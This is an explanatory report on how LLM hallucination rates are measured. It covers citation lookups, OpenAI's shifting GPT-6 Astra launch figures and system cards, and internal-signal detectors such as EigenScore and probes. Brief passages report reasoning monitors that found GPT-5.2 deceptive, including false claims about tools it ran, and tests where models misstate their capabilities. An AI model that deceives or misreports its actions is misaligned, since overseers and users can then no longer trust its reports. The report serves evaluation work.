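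Errors still reach the courts. beSpacific's *"Hallucinations" by West and Lexis AI?* (2026) describes an April 2026 decision in which a US appeals court found errors in a brief that a lawyer had prepared with CoCounsel. But we can't calculate a hallucination rate from court cases, because nobody knows how many briefs lawyers wrote with the same tool without incident.

### Looking up references automatically

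Hand grading is slow, so some testers check only whether a cited source exists, which software can do. In March 2026, Naser's *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* used this method to audit 69,557 academic references from ten models, five closed and five open. The models were small or mid-range and had no web search, and the references covered structural engineering, climate, biomedicine and AI.

The software searched for each reference in CrossRef, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar, three large databases of academic publications. It then scored the best match from 0 to 100:

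$$\text{score} = 100\,(0.6\,T + 0.2\,A + 0.2\,Y)$$

$T$ measures title similarity as the number of words the two titles share divided by the number of distinct words across both. $A$ and $Y$ measure agreement on the authors and year. A score of 80 or more is a confirmed match, and 65 to 79 is a probable one. In the main results, everything below 80 counts as hallucinated.

If a model gets the authors and year right but replaces two of the eight words in a title, the real and generated titles share six of their ten distinct words. The reference scores 76 and counts as hallucinated. A reference with the exact title and year but entirely wrong authors would score 80 and pass.

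On this measure, the closed models hallucinated 42.3% of their references and the open models 41.3%. Naser calls these figures means, but they pool all the references, so models that listed more references have more weight. If each model counts equally, the averages are 37.1% for closed models and 41.5% for open ones. Users can learn little from either gap, because the closed models alone ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

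The threshold for accepting a match matters far more. Accepting probable matches cuts the overall hallucination rate from 41.7% to 17.4%, and most of those matches should probably be accepted. Naser had GPT-4.1-mini search the web for 75 confirmed matches, 75 probable matches and 75 of the remaining references. It found all of the confirmed matches, 71 of the probable ones and 8 of the rest. Applying those shares to the full set suggests that about 17% of the references were to works that don't exist. Many of the others counted as hallucinated were real works with mangled details.

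Even 17% may be too low for a model that supplies references from memory. The strict rate was 74.1% when prompts asked for recent papers and 55.0% when they asked for foundational ones. The overall rate of 41.7% is lower than both, so it must include other references. Some prompts gave the models a list of real papers to choose from, and these probably lowered the overall rate.

Naser also argues that requests for citations cause models to make them up, because 3,030 control answers contained no references. But the control prompts told the models not to cite anything, so this result shows only that the models followed that instruction.

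Repeated sampling seems to work well on references, where there are many possible wrong answers. Of the titles that a model produced in only one of three runs, 28.6% had a confirmed match, compared with 88.9% of those it produced in at least two. The supplied lists may have exaggerated this difference, though, because they gave the model the same real papers in every run.

### Gaps in the database

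A good match shows that a cited source exists, but a failed search doesn't show that the source is made up, because the database may be incomplete. Real sources missing from the database produce false positives, as a grader with low specificity would. If 1% of references are made up and the database lacks 15% of the real ones, counting every failed search as a hallucination gives a rate of about 16%.

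*Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (Ovcharov, 2026) shows how large this effect can be. Four commercial models answered 100 questions about Ukrainian law, and software looked up the statutes they cited in a database built from court decisions. When the database had about 467,000 citation records, the models' measured hallucination rates were 15% to 21%. A version built ten weeks later had 331 million records, and the rates for the same answers fell to 0.1% to 1.1%.

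Ovcharov checked the flagged citations against a separate register of legislation. All 54 that the smaller database had flagged were real. The larger database flagged only four, and two of these gave article numbers beyond the end of the legal code. Another was a real article that no decision in the database had cited. Ovcharov couldn't tell whether the fourth was invented, repealed or missing from the register.

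Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked first of the four models with the smaller database and third with the larger one. The differences between models were within sampling error both times, so neither ranking meant much. A fuller database makes each flag more trustworthy, but when it leaves almost no flags, telling the models apart takes many more questions.

Gaps in the databases could also distort Naser's comparison between subjects. The strict hallucination rate was 50.1% in structural engineering and 26.6% in AI, and Naser attributes the difference to the models' training data. But if the databases cover AI papers better, AI would show a lower rate even if the models' references were equally reliable in both subjects.

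### Why support needs a reader

Even a complete database can't show that a source supports the claim. Lexis+ AI described a California rule on vehicle searches as good law and cited *People v. Lopez*, the case that had overturned it. The citation would pass a database lookup because the case is real. To find the error, a person or a model has to read the decision, as in the claim-by-claim checks of long answers.

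*Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tests whether models can tell if the cited page of a real legal source supports a claim. It reports that models mistakenly accept citations to the right case but the wrong page.

Reading the cited page isn't always enough to verify a legal claim. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that whether a source supports a claim also depends on factors such as jurisdiction and date. In the Stanford study, Lexis+ AI gave an outdated standard for judging abortion restrictions. It cited a real case that discussed the standard and that no court had overturned, but the Supreme Court had abandoned the standard in a different case in 2022. A grader who read only the cited case could have passed the answer.

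## A developer's own figure: OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra

A company that runs a closed model can measure things that outside testers can't, such as how often the model makes mistakes in conversations with real users. Companies publish some of these results on launch pages and in system cards, which describe a model's tests and safeguards. Outsiders mostly have to take the figures on trust. The launch of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 shows how little information they may get for judging such figures.

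### Three versions of one figure

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the launch page. From 2:23 p.m. to 3:11 p.m. Eastern time on 3 September, the page listed hallucination rates of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. By 5:20 p.m. the figures were 2% and 9.4%. By the following evening they were back to 4.2% and 12.2%, which also appear in a later copy of the page, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

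OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points, depending on the run, the checkpoint (the saved version of the model) and the scaffold (the software around it). The company said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate for the available model. This doesn't explain what changed in this benchmark, though it's a reasonable account of benchmarks in general. Noise of a few points is also a serious problem when the figure is 4.2%. Astra's rate was about a third of Sol's in the first and last versions of the page, and about a fifth in the middle one.

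Both models' rates fell and rose together, which suggests that OpenAI changed something about the test, such as the questions, the grader or the settings. A new checkpoint of Astra wouldn't have changed Sol's rate. The changes could also be due to chance, but a reader can't judge that without knowing the number of test items.

Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, complained to Forlini that the system card didn't state even this. If the two Astra figures came from separate samples of equal size, a drop from 4.2% to 2% would be within the 95% margin on a test of up to about 475 items. On 5,000 items the margin would be about 0.7 points, and luck would be a very poor explanation. (Reruns on the same items usually vary less, so the real cut-off is probably lower than 475.)

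Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, was less troubled. He told Forlini that scores often shift in the last hours before a launch because the model and the test settings are still changing. But he wanted companies to report what changed when they revise a number, and a one-sentence explanation would have been enough here.

### What the 4.2% may measure

The 4.2% may not be a rate of factual errors. OpenAI lists it in the launch page's table of alignment results as an "internal hallucination benchmark", which it doesn't define. The only hallucination test the page's text describes is a "capability-hallucination evaluation", which checks for misleading claims about what the model can do. A model would fail such a test by promising to email someone when it has no way to send email.

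The numbers fit this reading. OpenAI says that in one evaluation Astra was three times less likely than Sol to misrepresent its capabilities, and 12.2% is 2.9 times 4.2%. If the two tests are the same, we can learn almost nothing from the figure about how often Astra gets a date or a drug dose wrong. It would still count as a hallucination rate, but many readers of the launch page would have thought it covered more.

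OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test of factual errors in a short section on hallucinations. OpenAI took ChatGPT conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged a mistake, removed identifying details, and had the new model answer. It reports whether the new answer contains any error and whether it repeats the flagged one. According to OpenAI, Astra makes "substantially fewer" factual errors than Sol and is much less likely to repeat the flagged ones, with the largest gains at low reasoning settings.

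That section shows its results in a chart and gives no rates in the text. It also doesn't include how many conversations OpenAI used, what graded the answers or how often the grader agreed with people. Elsewhere in the same card, OpenAI prints 95% confidence intervals for a test of prompts designed to defeat the model's safeguards. It also reports, in a comparison of coding behaviour, that GPT-6 Sol got 42 serious flags on 50,319 tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol got 66. A reader can use those counts to check whether the difference could be luck, but the hallucination section doesn't give enough information for the same check.

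The card also has a change log. One entry records that OpenAI revised Astra's scores on HealthBench, a set of health tests, because it had misconfigured the earlier runs. None of the entries is about hallucination.

### Testing on what users really ask

The overall hallucination rate of a product depends on what people use it for. If $w_k$ is the share of conversations of type $k$ and $h_k$ is the hallucination rate for that type, the overall rate is

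$$h = \sum_k w_k h_k$$

Suppose a model makes errors in 1% of conversations about editing a user's own text and in 15% of those about facts. The overall rate is 2.4% if a tenth of conversations are about facts, and 5.2% if three-tenths are. An outsider can estimate the two error rates by writing test prompts, but only the company knows the share of each kind of conversation. The company also has the users' real prompts, with the typos, missing context and long exchanges that benchmark questions tend to lack.

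For its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI made good use of this advantage by running its models on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. A grader model with web access checked the answers for major and minor errors. The share of claims containing an error was 65% lower for GPT-5's reasoning model than for the older o3, and 26% lower for its fast model than for GPT-4o. The share of answers with at least one major error was 78% and 44% lower for the same two comparisons.

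People checked some of the claims independently and agreed with the grader on 75% of them. OpenAI reviewed the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to find more real errors than the people did. This may well be true, since a model with a search engine can keep searching for longer than a person would. But OpenAI was judging these disagreements in a test of its own model.

The 75% is also hard to interpret without knowing how OpenAI chose the claims. Suppose the grader flags 5% of all claims, and people check a random sample of 1,000. At 75% agreement, they would disagree with the grader on 250 claims. At most 50 of those could be flagged claims, so at least 200 would be claims that the grader passed and the people thought false, which is the opposite of what OpenAI found. Most likely, the sample contained an unusually large share of flagged claims, in which case the 75% doesn't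 apply to ordinary answers. Either way, the figure doesn't give the separate error rates needed to correct for the grader's mistakes.

OpenAI also ran a test that outsiders can repeat, using prompts from the public LongFact and FActScore sets. The o3 model listed the claims in each answer, then searched the web and marked each claim true, false or unsure, working in batches of ten. OpenAI published the grading prompts in an appendix, so others can check the company's figures or run the same test on newer models and competitors' models.

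OpenAI used much the same method for GPT-5.2 in its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025), reporting errors per claim and per answer on representative prompts. The news site Aigazine reports error rates of 0.8% of claims and 5.8% of answers for GPT-5.2's reasoning model. OpenAI also found that, with web browsing, fewer than 1% of claims were hallucinations in each of five subject areas, including law, tax and current events. HalluHard found that about 36% of the same model's legal claims failed with web search, but it used deliberately hard questions and also counted claims with faulty citations as failures.

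### The switch to flagged conversations

By GPT-5.6, OpenAI was basing the hallucination section of its card on conversations that users had flagged, which it said were "not a representative slice of all production traffic". In the Astra card it went further and warned readers not to interpret the error rates as production rates. The contents list of OpenAI's October card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), has the same heading for flagged cases.

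Hard cases are useful to a developer once ordinary prompts produce few errors. But outside researchers can build a stress test themselves, and with the change they lost the one kind of figure they couldn't produce, an estimate of how often ChatGPT is wrong in normal use.

The new test probably favours new models too. Suppose an old model and a new one are each wrong on 10% of prompts, but on different prompts. If testers run both models on the prompts the old one got wrong, the old model will tend to do much worse, even though the two are equally reliable overall. OpenAI makes this point about another test in the Astra card, saying that earlier models' low scores are expected because the prompts were designed to defeat them. OpenAI doesn't say which earlier models produced the flagged conversations, so the effect on the comparison between Astra and Sol could be large or negligible.

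Flags also come only from users who noticed that something was wrong. A made-up citation that nobody looked up will never enter the test.

The GPT-5.6 card describes another method, which starts from real ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI takes each conversation up to a certain point, has the new model write the next reply, and uses a judge model to label that reply for various kinds of misbehaviour, including fabricated facts. To check the method, OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 and compared the results with what GPT-5.5 had actually done. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 2% might typically be estimated as 3% or 1.3%, and half the estimates were further off than that.

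This is too rough to tell two good models apart, though a comparison between two simulations should be more accurate because some of the errors cancel. OpenAI says that the rate of fabricated facts is very low, but also that the judge for this category has lower precision, meaning that more of its flags are false alarms.

Developers can also read the reasoning a model generates before it answers, which companies mostly hide from users. OpenAI ran monitors over this reasoning in large samples of pre-release traffic and reported that GPT-5.2's reasoning model was deceptive 1.6% of the time. The category includes fabricated facts and citations, and answers that sound more confident than the reasoning behind them. It also includes false claims about which tools the model ran, and it excludes unintentional mistakes that appear in both the reasoning and the answer, so the 1.6% is not a hallucination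 rate.

Anthropic uses different categories from OpenAI. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic tests separately for factual hallucinations and "input hallucinations", which presumably concern material the user supplied or left out. It also tests whether the model accepts false premises or gives in to pressure. Mythos Preview did better than earlier Claude models on nearly every measure. These results can't be compared with OpenAI's figures because the two companies use different prompts and definitions.

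### What a model name leaves open

OpenAI may have measured Astra's 4.2% hallucination rate on a different setup from the one a customer uses. According to the launch page, each score is the best achieved at any level of reasoning effort, and OpenAI ran the tests in its research environment or through its API, where system prompts and tools can differ from those in ChatGPT. A footnote adds that the comparison model in the table, GPT-5.6 Sol, is slightly different from the version used in ordinary ChatGPT conversations.

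OpenAI ran its safety tests for an August update to GPT-5.6 at the lowest reasoning settings because it said these cover the vast majority of usage. If the same is true of Astra, a figure based on its best result at any effort level describes how the model performs for a minority of its users.

Sometimes one name covers several models. When GPT-5 launched, a router in ChatGPT decides whether a fast model or a slower reasoning model answers each question, and smaller versions take over once a user reaches a usage limit. OpenAI tested three of these on SimpleQA, without web search. Its rates appear to be shares of all questions, which allows the other columns to be worked out:

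| Model | Correct | Wrong | Neither | Wrong, out of correct and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 fast model | 46% | 47% | 7% | 51% |
| GPT-5 reasoning model | 55% | 40% | 5% | 42% |
| GPT-5 small reasoning model | 22% | 26% | 52% | 54% |

A person who used up the day's allowance could therefore go from a model that answers nearly every question to one that declines half of them, both under the name "GPT-5".

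The wording of a request can also change the rate. When OpenAI removed the images from a set of questions about charts, GPT-5.2 made up answers more often than earlier models had. OpenAI found that this was partly because some prompts required a strict format, such as a single integer, and the model followed that instruction instead of pointing out that the image was missing.

The software around a model can matter even more, at least for difficult tasks. Forlini reports that Astra scored 63% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of solving unfamiliar puzzles, with the benchmark's standard tools and 99.9% with a more powerful set. Neither figure measures hallucination, but a gap that large is a good reason to distrust any score reported without a description of the setup.

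Companies also change models after launch. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published on 27 October, reports that OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October to respond better to people in distress. In OpenAI's tests of both versions on SimpleQA, the hallucination rate rose from 49% to 52% and accuracy fell from 46% to 44%. The change is small and could be partly noise, but it came with an update unrelated to trivia questions.

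An outsider would have struggled to notice the change. Telling 49% from 52% takes about 2,100 questions per version if each version gets a separate sample. Asking both versions the same questions would take fewer, but the tester would need to have run them before the update. Updates are also frequent. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists cards for two October 2026 updates to GPT-6 Luna alone. Testers can catch at least the larger changes by recording the date of every test and regularly rerunning a fixed set of questions.

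### Assessors inside the companies

Some outsiders now have better access. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, would have access like that of employees. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in METR's reports but can't veto the reports. In November OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

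These arrangements will improve hallucination figures only if assessors also examine factual errors, which is far from certain when they and the companies have more dramatic risks to worry about. An assessor could check a figure like Astra's 4.2% without access to the model's weights, using the test items, the grader's instructions, the exact settings and a random sample of graded answers. To estimate the rate in normal use, the assessor would also need a representative sample of user conversations, which raises privacy problems.

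## Testing internal signals against graded answers

Assessors inside a company could look for signs of hallucination in a model's activations, which outsiders can't access. Researchers have tested many such signs on open models, and their results give a rough idea of what outsiders are missing.

Researchers usually test an internal signal by having an open model answer a few thousand questions while software records its activations. They compute the signal for each answer, and a grader marks each answer as correct or a hallucination. They then report an AUROC, or sometimes a correlation between the signal and a score for the answer's quality. The test needs an answer key even if the signal doesn't, so faulty grades can make a signal look better or worse than it is. Some signals are fixed formulas, while others are probes, which are small classifiers trained on the activations behind graded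 answers. Researchers have to test probes on answers left out of the training.

### Answers, prompts and models

An AUROC for one model measures how well a signal separates that model's false answers from its true ones. Researchers need separate evidence to claim that the signal follows the error rate when the prompt changes, and further evidence to claim that it shows which of several models hallucinates most.

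A measure called layer-wise usable information shows how they can come apart. Kim, Lamb and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting LLM Hallucination Through Layer-wise Information Deficiency*, gave models a passage and a question about it. At every layer $\ell$ they used the activations to predict each word of the question, once with the passage in the prompt and once without. The score adds up how much the passage helped:

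$$LI = \sum_{\ell} \left[ H_\ell(Q \mid \varnothing) - H_\ell(Q \mid C) \right]$$

$H_\ell$ is the average number of bits needed per token of the question $Q$, given either the passage $C$ or no passage ($\varnothing$). A low score is supposed to mean that the model has too little information to answer. The formula doesn't include the answer, so a true and a false answer to the same question get the same score. Kim, Lamb and colleagues mainly tested whether the score could identify questions that the passage doesn't answer. Identifying these questions isn't the same as finding hallucinations, because a model can correctly reply that it doesn't know.

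In one example, the model read a story about a fish named Asta. It correctly gave the fish's name but wrongly answered a question that the story doesn't resolve. With a prompt to answer or say "don't know", the correct answer scored −0.7 and the wrong one −1.4. Without that instruction, they scored −6.8 and −7.7. The correct answer scored higher under each prompt, so the AUROC is 1 for each. Pooling the four answers lowers the AUROC to 0.75, because the correct answer at −6.8 ranks below the wrong one at −1.4. Four answers are far too few to judge the measure, but they show that a prompt can change a score much more than correctness does.

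A prompt can also produce high scores that barely separate answerable from unanswerable questions. On 100 examples from another set, "Is this question answerable?" produced some of the highest average scores, but they differed by only 0.001 between the two groups. "Do you like your answer?" produced lower scores but a gap of 0.184.

A measure can also rank models well without distinguishing a model's wrong answers from its right ones. Larger models tend to make fewer mistakes on trivia, so parameter count would predict their hallucination rates fairly well. But parameter count is the same for every answer a model gives, so its AUROC within any one model is 0.5.

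None of this evidence shows that a signal causes hallucination. In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) trained probes on seven small models. They then pushed each model's activations along the direction the probe had found, which corrected no false answers.

### EigenScore

EigenScore applies the idea behind repeated sampling to activations instead of text. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *INSIDE*, had a model answer each question ten times. For each answer they took the activations at the last token in the middle layer, a list of several thousand numbers. They then computed a ten-by-ten covariance matrix, which shows how similar the lists are to one another, and added 0.001 to each entry on its diagonal. EigenScore is the average logarithm of the matrix's eigenvalues:

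$$E = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \log \lambda_i$$

Here $K$ is the number of answers. When the answers have similar meanings, most eigenvalues are close to zero and the score is low. For two answers whose lists each have a variance of 1 and have a correlation of $r$ with each other, the eigenvalues are about $1+r$ and $1-r$. The score is about 0 if the lists are uncorrelated, −0.83 if their correlation is 0.9, and −3.1 if they are identical.

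Comparing average EigenScores between models would be a mistake because the score depends on the size of a model's activations. Doubling every activation multiplies the eigenvalues by four, which adds about 1.39 to the score if the eigenvalues are well above 0.001. This hardly affects comparisons within one model, since all the scores rise together.

Chen and colleagues tested EigenScore on three open models. With LLaMA-7B, EigenScore had an AUROC of 0.771 on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries. Lexical similarity, which uses no internals and only measures how many words the sampled answers share, scored 0.759. EigenScore led by more on SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages (0.812 against 0.764), but trailed slightly on TriviaQA (0.829 against 0.840).

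EigenScore also has the main weakness of repeated sampling, since a false answer that the model repeats ten times gets a low score. Chen and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by cutting off extreme activations, but this raised AUROC by only about 0.01.

### Replacing the labels

Those AUROCs depend on labels from ROUGE-L, which compares an answer with the reference by finding the longest series of words that occur in both in the same order. If that series has $L$ words, the answer $n$ and the reference $m$, the score is

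$$F = \frac{2L}{m+n}$$

Chen and colleagues counted an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L score was above 0.5, while other researchers use 0.3. If the question is when Jane Austen's *Pride and Prejudice* came out and the reference is "1813", the answer "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813" scores 0.15 and is counted as a hallucination. But the wrong answer "23 episodes" scores 0.5 when the reference is "24 episodes", and passes at the lower threshold. With a one-word reference and a threshold of 0.3, every answer of six or more words fails, however accurate it is.

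*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested how much this matters. Its researchers had Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B answer questions from NQ-Open (a version of Natural Questions), SQuAD and TriviaQA. They computed six signals and measured each one's AUROC twice, first with ROUGE-L labels and then with labels from GPT-4o-mini, which compared each answer's meaning with the reference. The largest drops were for Mistral on NQ-Open:

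| Signal | AUROC with ROUGE labels | AUROC with model-grader labels |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.718 | 0.645 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |
| EigenScore | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| eRank | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| LogDet | 0.628 | 0.508 |
| Answer length, for comparison | 0.934 | 0.634 |

Perplexity measures how improbable an answer's words were under the model that generated them, and length-normalised entropy averages a similar quantity over several answers. eRank and LogDet measure how varied the activations are within one answer.

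The paper reports that perplexity's score fell by 45.9%, dividing the drop of 0.268 by the final score of 0.584. Dividing by the starting score, as is usual, gives 31%. Neither percentage is very informative, because a useless signal scores 0.5, not zero. Perplexity fell from 0.352 above chance to 0.084, losing about three-quarters of its apparent ability to detect hallucinations, while EigenScore lost a little over half.

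The fall was so large because Mistral tended to answer in sentences. ROUGE accepted 7.8% of its NQ-Open answers and the model grader accepted 39.0%, so ROUGE rejected at least four-fifths of the answers the grader accepted. When the prompt included five examples of short answers, ROUGE accepted 20.9% and EigenScore fell less, from 0.789 to 0.686. Some signals improved with the better labels, such as semantic entropy for Llama on TriviaQA, which rose from 0.769 to 0.832.

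Three people checked 200 of Mistral's answers. The reported agreement with them was 0.72 for the model grader and 0.14 for ROUGE. But the researchers had picked answers on which the grader and ROUGE disagreed, so these figures exaggerate ROUGE's faults and don't show how often the grader errs on ordinary answers. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*. They drew 450 questions at random and had four people judge each answer. Model graders agreed with people more closely than ROUGE did.

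### Answer length as a rival explanation

Wrong labels don't always favour one signal over another. Santilli and colleagues derived what happens when labelling errors have nothing to do with the signal, and their result simplifies to

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{measured}} - 0.5 = (\text{AUROC}_{\text{true}} - 0.5)(a + b - 1)$$

Here $a$ is the share of answers labelled correct that really are correct, and $b$ is the share of answers labelled hallucinations that really are hallucinations. If both are 90%, a true AUROC of 0.80 is measured as 0.74. Every signal's AUROC moves towards 0.5 by the same factor, so the ranking of the signals stays the same.

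ROUGE's errors, by contrast, depend on answer length, as do many of the signals. In *The Illusion of Progress*, EigenScore's correlation with answer length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral. Its measured performance therefore improved when it flagged long answers that ROUGE had wrongly labelled as hallucinations. With ROUGE labels, length alone scored higher than all six signals in the table above.

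Even with the better labels, answer length performed about as well as EigenScore. Averaged over the three question sets, EigenScore had an AUROC of 0.686 for Llama and 0.656 for Mistral, while the average length of the sampled answers had 0.680 and 0.645. With example answers in the prompt, average length beat EigenScore on Mistral (0.713 against 0.694) but not on Llama. Semantic entropy beat average length in all four comparisons.

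The main reason is that wrong answers tended to be longer, perhaps because a model that makes a mistake then elaborates on it. Refusals may also have contributed, since the researchers counted them as hallucinations. With the example answers, Llama declined 19% of the NQ-Open questions, and a refusal is usually longer than a correct answer such as "Paris".

If long answers are wrong more often, length alone helps predict hallucinations. Anyone can count the words in a closed model's reply, so an internal signal is useful only if it adds information beyond length. Comparing answers of similar length tests this. Suppose 10 of 100 short answers and 50 of 100 long ones are hallucinations. A signal that only distinguishes long answers from short ones will have an AUROC of 0.74 on all 200 answers, but 0.5 within each group.

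Santilli and colleagues found that length ranked last when model graders supplied the labels. They had asked the models for "a single brief but complete sentence", which probably left less variation in length for a detector to use. Researchers therefore have to measure the length baseline again for each new set of answers.

Detectors can use shortcuts other than length. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that, in models that describe images, detectors that use internal signals depend partly on a token's position in the text. A standard AUROC doesn't reveal this dependence.

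### What a lack of access costs

OpenHalDet, the benchmark of 16 detectors and 17 datasets, gives the broadest comparison. Access to internals or probabilities hardly mattered for one of its four main models, Llama-3.2-3B, where the mean AUROC was 0.661 for detectors that use only text, 0.665 for those that use probabilities and 0.659 for those that use internals. With Qwen3-8B, the figures were 0.606, 0.646 and 0.650.

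But a tester with full access would choose the best detector, not an average one, and the detectors that use internals vary a lot. On question answering, the best detector of each kind scored as follows:

| Model | Text only | With probabilities | With internals | EigenScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.737 | 0.760 | 0.820 | 0.620 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.712 | 0.712 | 0.784 | 0.645 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.626 | 0.769 | 0.809 | 0.594 |
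| Qwen3-14B | 0.644 | 0.739 | 0.783 | 0.598 |

By this measure, AUROC is between 0.07 and 0.18 lower for a tester who sees only text. EigenScore doesn't account for any of that gap. It scored lower than lexical similarity on all four models, whereas Chen and colleagues mostly found the reverse. Li and colleagues used five sampled answers instead of ten, and by default they averaged the activations over a whole answer, which Chen and colleagues had found to work less well. These choices may have lowered EigenScore's results.

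The gap in the table also reflects training. On two of the models the winner was a probe that had learned from graded answers in the same datasets, while the text-only detectors had no training at all. (The winner on the other two, MIND, trains on activations without grades.)

A fairer comparison would train a text classifier on the same data. *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) did this for faithfulness errors, using 15,090 graded answers from RAGTruth, a dataset of answers based on supplied documents. The probes had an AUROC of 0.879 to 0.894 and the text classifier had 0.864, so the best probe led by only 0.03. Averaging a probe's score with the classifier's raised the AUROC to 0.924, 0.06 above the classifier alone. The activations came from separate open models that read the answers afterwards, rather than from the models that wrote them.

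Other comparisons from 2026 found gaps of different sizes, and even in different directions. Roy and colleagues found that output probabilities beat probes on all five of their models with at least 410 million parameters. For Qwen2.5-7B, the AUROC was 0.752 for output probabilities and 0.671 for probes. But they had only 500 questions to train and test each probe, and they counted an answer as correct only if it exactly matched the reference, so a correct answer with extra words was marked wrong. By contrast, *A Benchmark for Hallucination Detection in VLMs for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* (2026) reports that a detector with access to internals led by 0.195 on average across five models that interpret medical images.

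*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) compared 22 methods. On HaluBench, a set of questions from several fields, two supervised probes averaged 0.88 across 12 models, and SelfCheckGPT averaged 0.56. EigenScore, tested on only one model, scored 0.50. Nearly every method was close to chance on RAGTruth, where Rathmayr and colleagues' probes did so well. *PARALLAX* used only 500 examples from that dataset, so its probes may have had too little training data.

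These studies suggest that access to a model's internals helps little with a fixed formula such as EigenScore. It helps more if one can train a detector, perhaps raising AUROC by about 0.1 on short questions and by 0.03 to 0.06 when a source document is available to check against.

### What a new measure should have to show

Researchers should test a new internal measure against labels from a grader that judges meaning, and have people check a random sample of those labels. They should also report the AUROC of answer length on the same answers, and how well the measure does among answers of similar length. OpenHalDet meets the labeling condition better than ROUGE-based studies did, but its 16 detectors do not include answer length.

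The measure should then work on data that wasn't used to design it. Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested DRIFT, a probe that reads the changes in activations between layers, on datasets it hadn't trained on. A version trained on HaluBench scored 0.80 on that dataset and between 0.48 and 0.60 on five others. A version trained on RAGTruth scored 0.31 on HaluBench, so it usually ranked correct answers as more suspicious than hallucinations.

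New data doesn't help if it has the same flaw. In four of the six datasets, the prompt included both a correct and a false answer. On one of these, HaluEval, comparing the wording of the two answers gave an AUROC of 0.98 without using the model's internals. DRIFT scored 0.96 on that dataset, but only 0.62 when the model wrote its own answers.

Researchers should also say in advance whether a high value of the signal means more hallucination or less. If they decide afterwards, even noise looks slightly informative. With 50 hallucinations and 50 correct answers, a useless signal's AUROC has a standard error of about 0.06, and reversing the signal whenever its AUROC falls below 0.5 raises the average AUROC from 0.5 to about 0.55.

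This may have happened in both of the main comparisons. OpenHalDet's main table has more than 500 AUROCs, about 50 of which are between 0.50 and 0.53, but none is below 0.50, although chance alone should have put some there. In *The Illusion of Progress*, longer answers from Mistral had lower perplexity, and ROUGE mostly labelled the longer answers as hallucinations. High perplexity should therefore have gone with answers that ROUGE accepted, which would normally give an AUROC below 0.5. The reported 0.852 makes more sense if the researchers reversed the sign. If so, the paper's largest drop is for a signal that ranked answers in the wrong direction before the reversal.

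Showing that a measure predicts which models hallucinate most also requires testing it on many models, including some the researcher hadn't examined when choosing the measure. With four models, a useless measure has a 1 in 24 chance of ranking them all correctly, or 1 in 12 if the reverse order also counts. A researcher who tries ten unrelated measures and accepts either order will more likely than not find one that fits perfectly.

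## Information Emergence: an internal quantity linked to hallucination

In *Quantifying Semantic Emergence in Language Models*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024; not the EigenScore group) proposed Information Emergence (IE), an internal signal meant to measure how well a model extracts meaning from text. They reported a link between IE and a type of mistake made by GPT2-XL, an open model from 2019. They also applied IE to closed models by computing values for text from GPT-4 and Claude 3. The conference version, which has the same title (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025), adds some experiments but has the same hallucination results, which no independent group seems to have replicated.

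A real link between Information Emergence (IE) and hallucination would let an outsider learn something about a closed model's errors without an answer key. But the evidence for it is weak, and many of the reported IE values are above the mathematical maximum.

### Mutual information

IE builds on mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

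$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$$

$H(X)$ is the entropy of $X$, and $H(X \mid Y)$ is the average entropy that remains once $Y$ is known. A roll of a fair die has an entropy of 2.58 bits. If someone reveals whether the roll was even, three equally likely numbers remain, with an entropy of 1.58 bits. The difference, 1 bit, is the mutual information between the roll and that hint.

The mutual information is zero if $Y$ provides no information about $X$, and equals $H(X)$ if $Y$ determines $X$ completely, since no uncertainty remains. For a discrete variable $X$, such as a die roll or a piece of text, $H(X)$ is the maximum because the remaining entropy can't be negative.

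### The formula

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a list of activations, which the next layer turns into a new list. A token's activations can depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the last token's activations can reflect the whole sequence, while the first token's reflect only that token.

IE compares how much information passes from layer $\ell$ to the next for a whole sequence and for single tokens:

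$$E(\ell) = I\left(h^{\text{ma}}_{\ell+1};\, h^{\text{ma}}_{\ell}\right) - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} I\left(h^{\text{mi},t}_{\ell+1};\, h^{\text{mi},t}_{\ell}\right)$$

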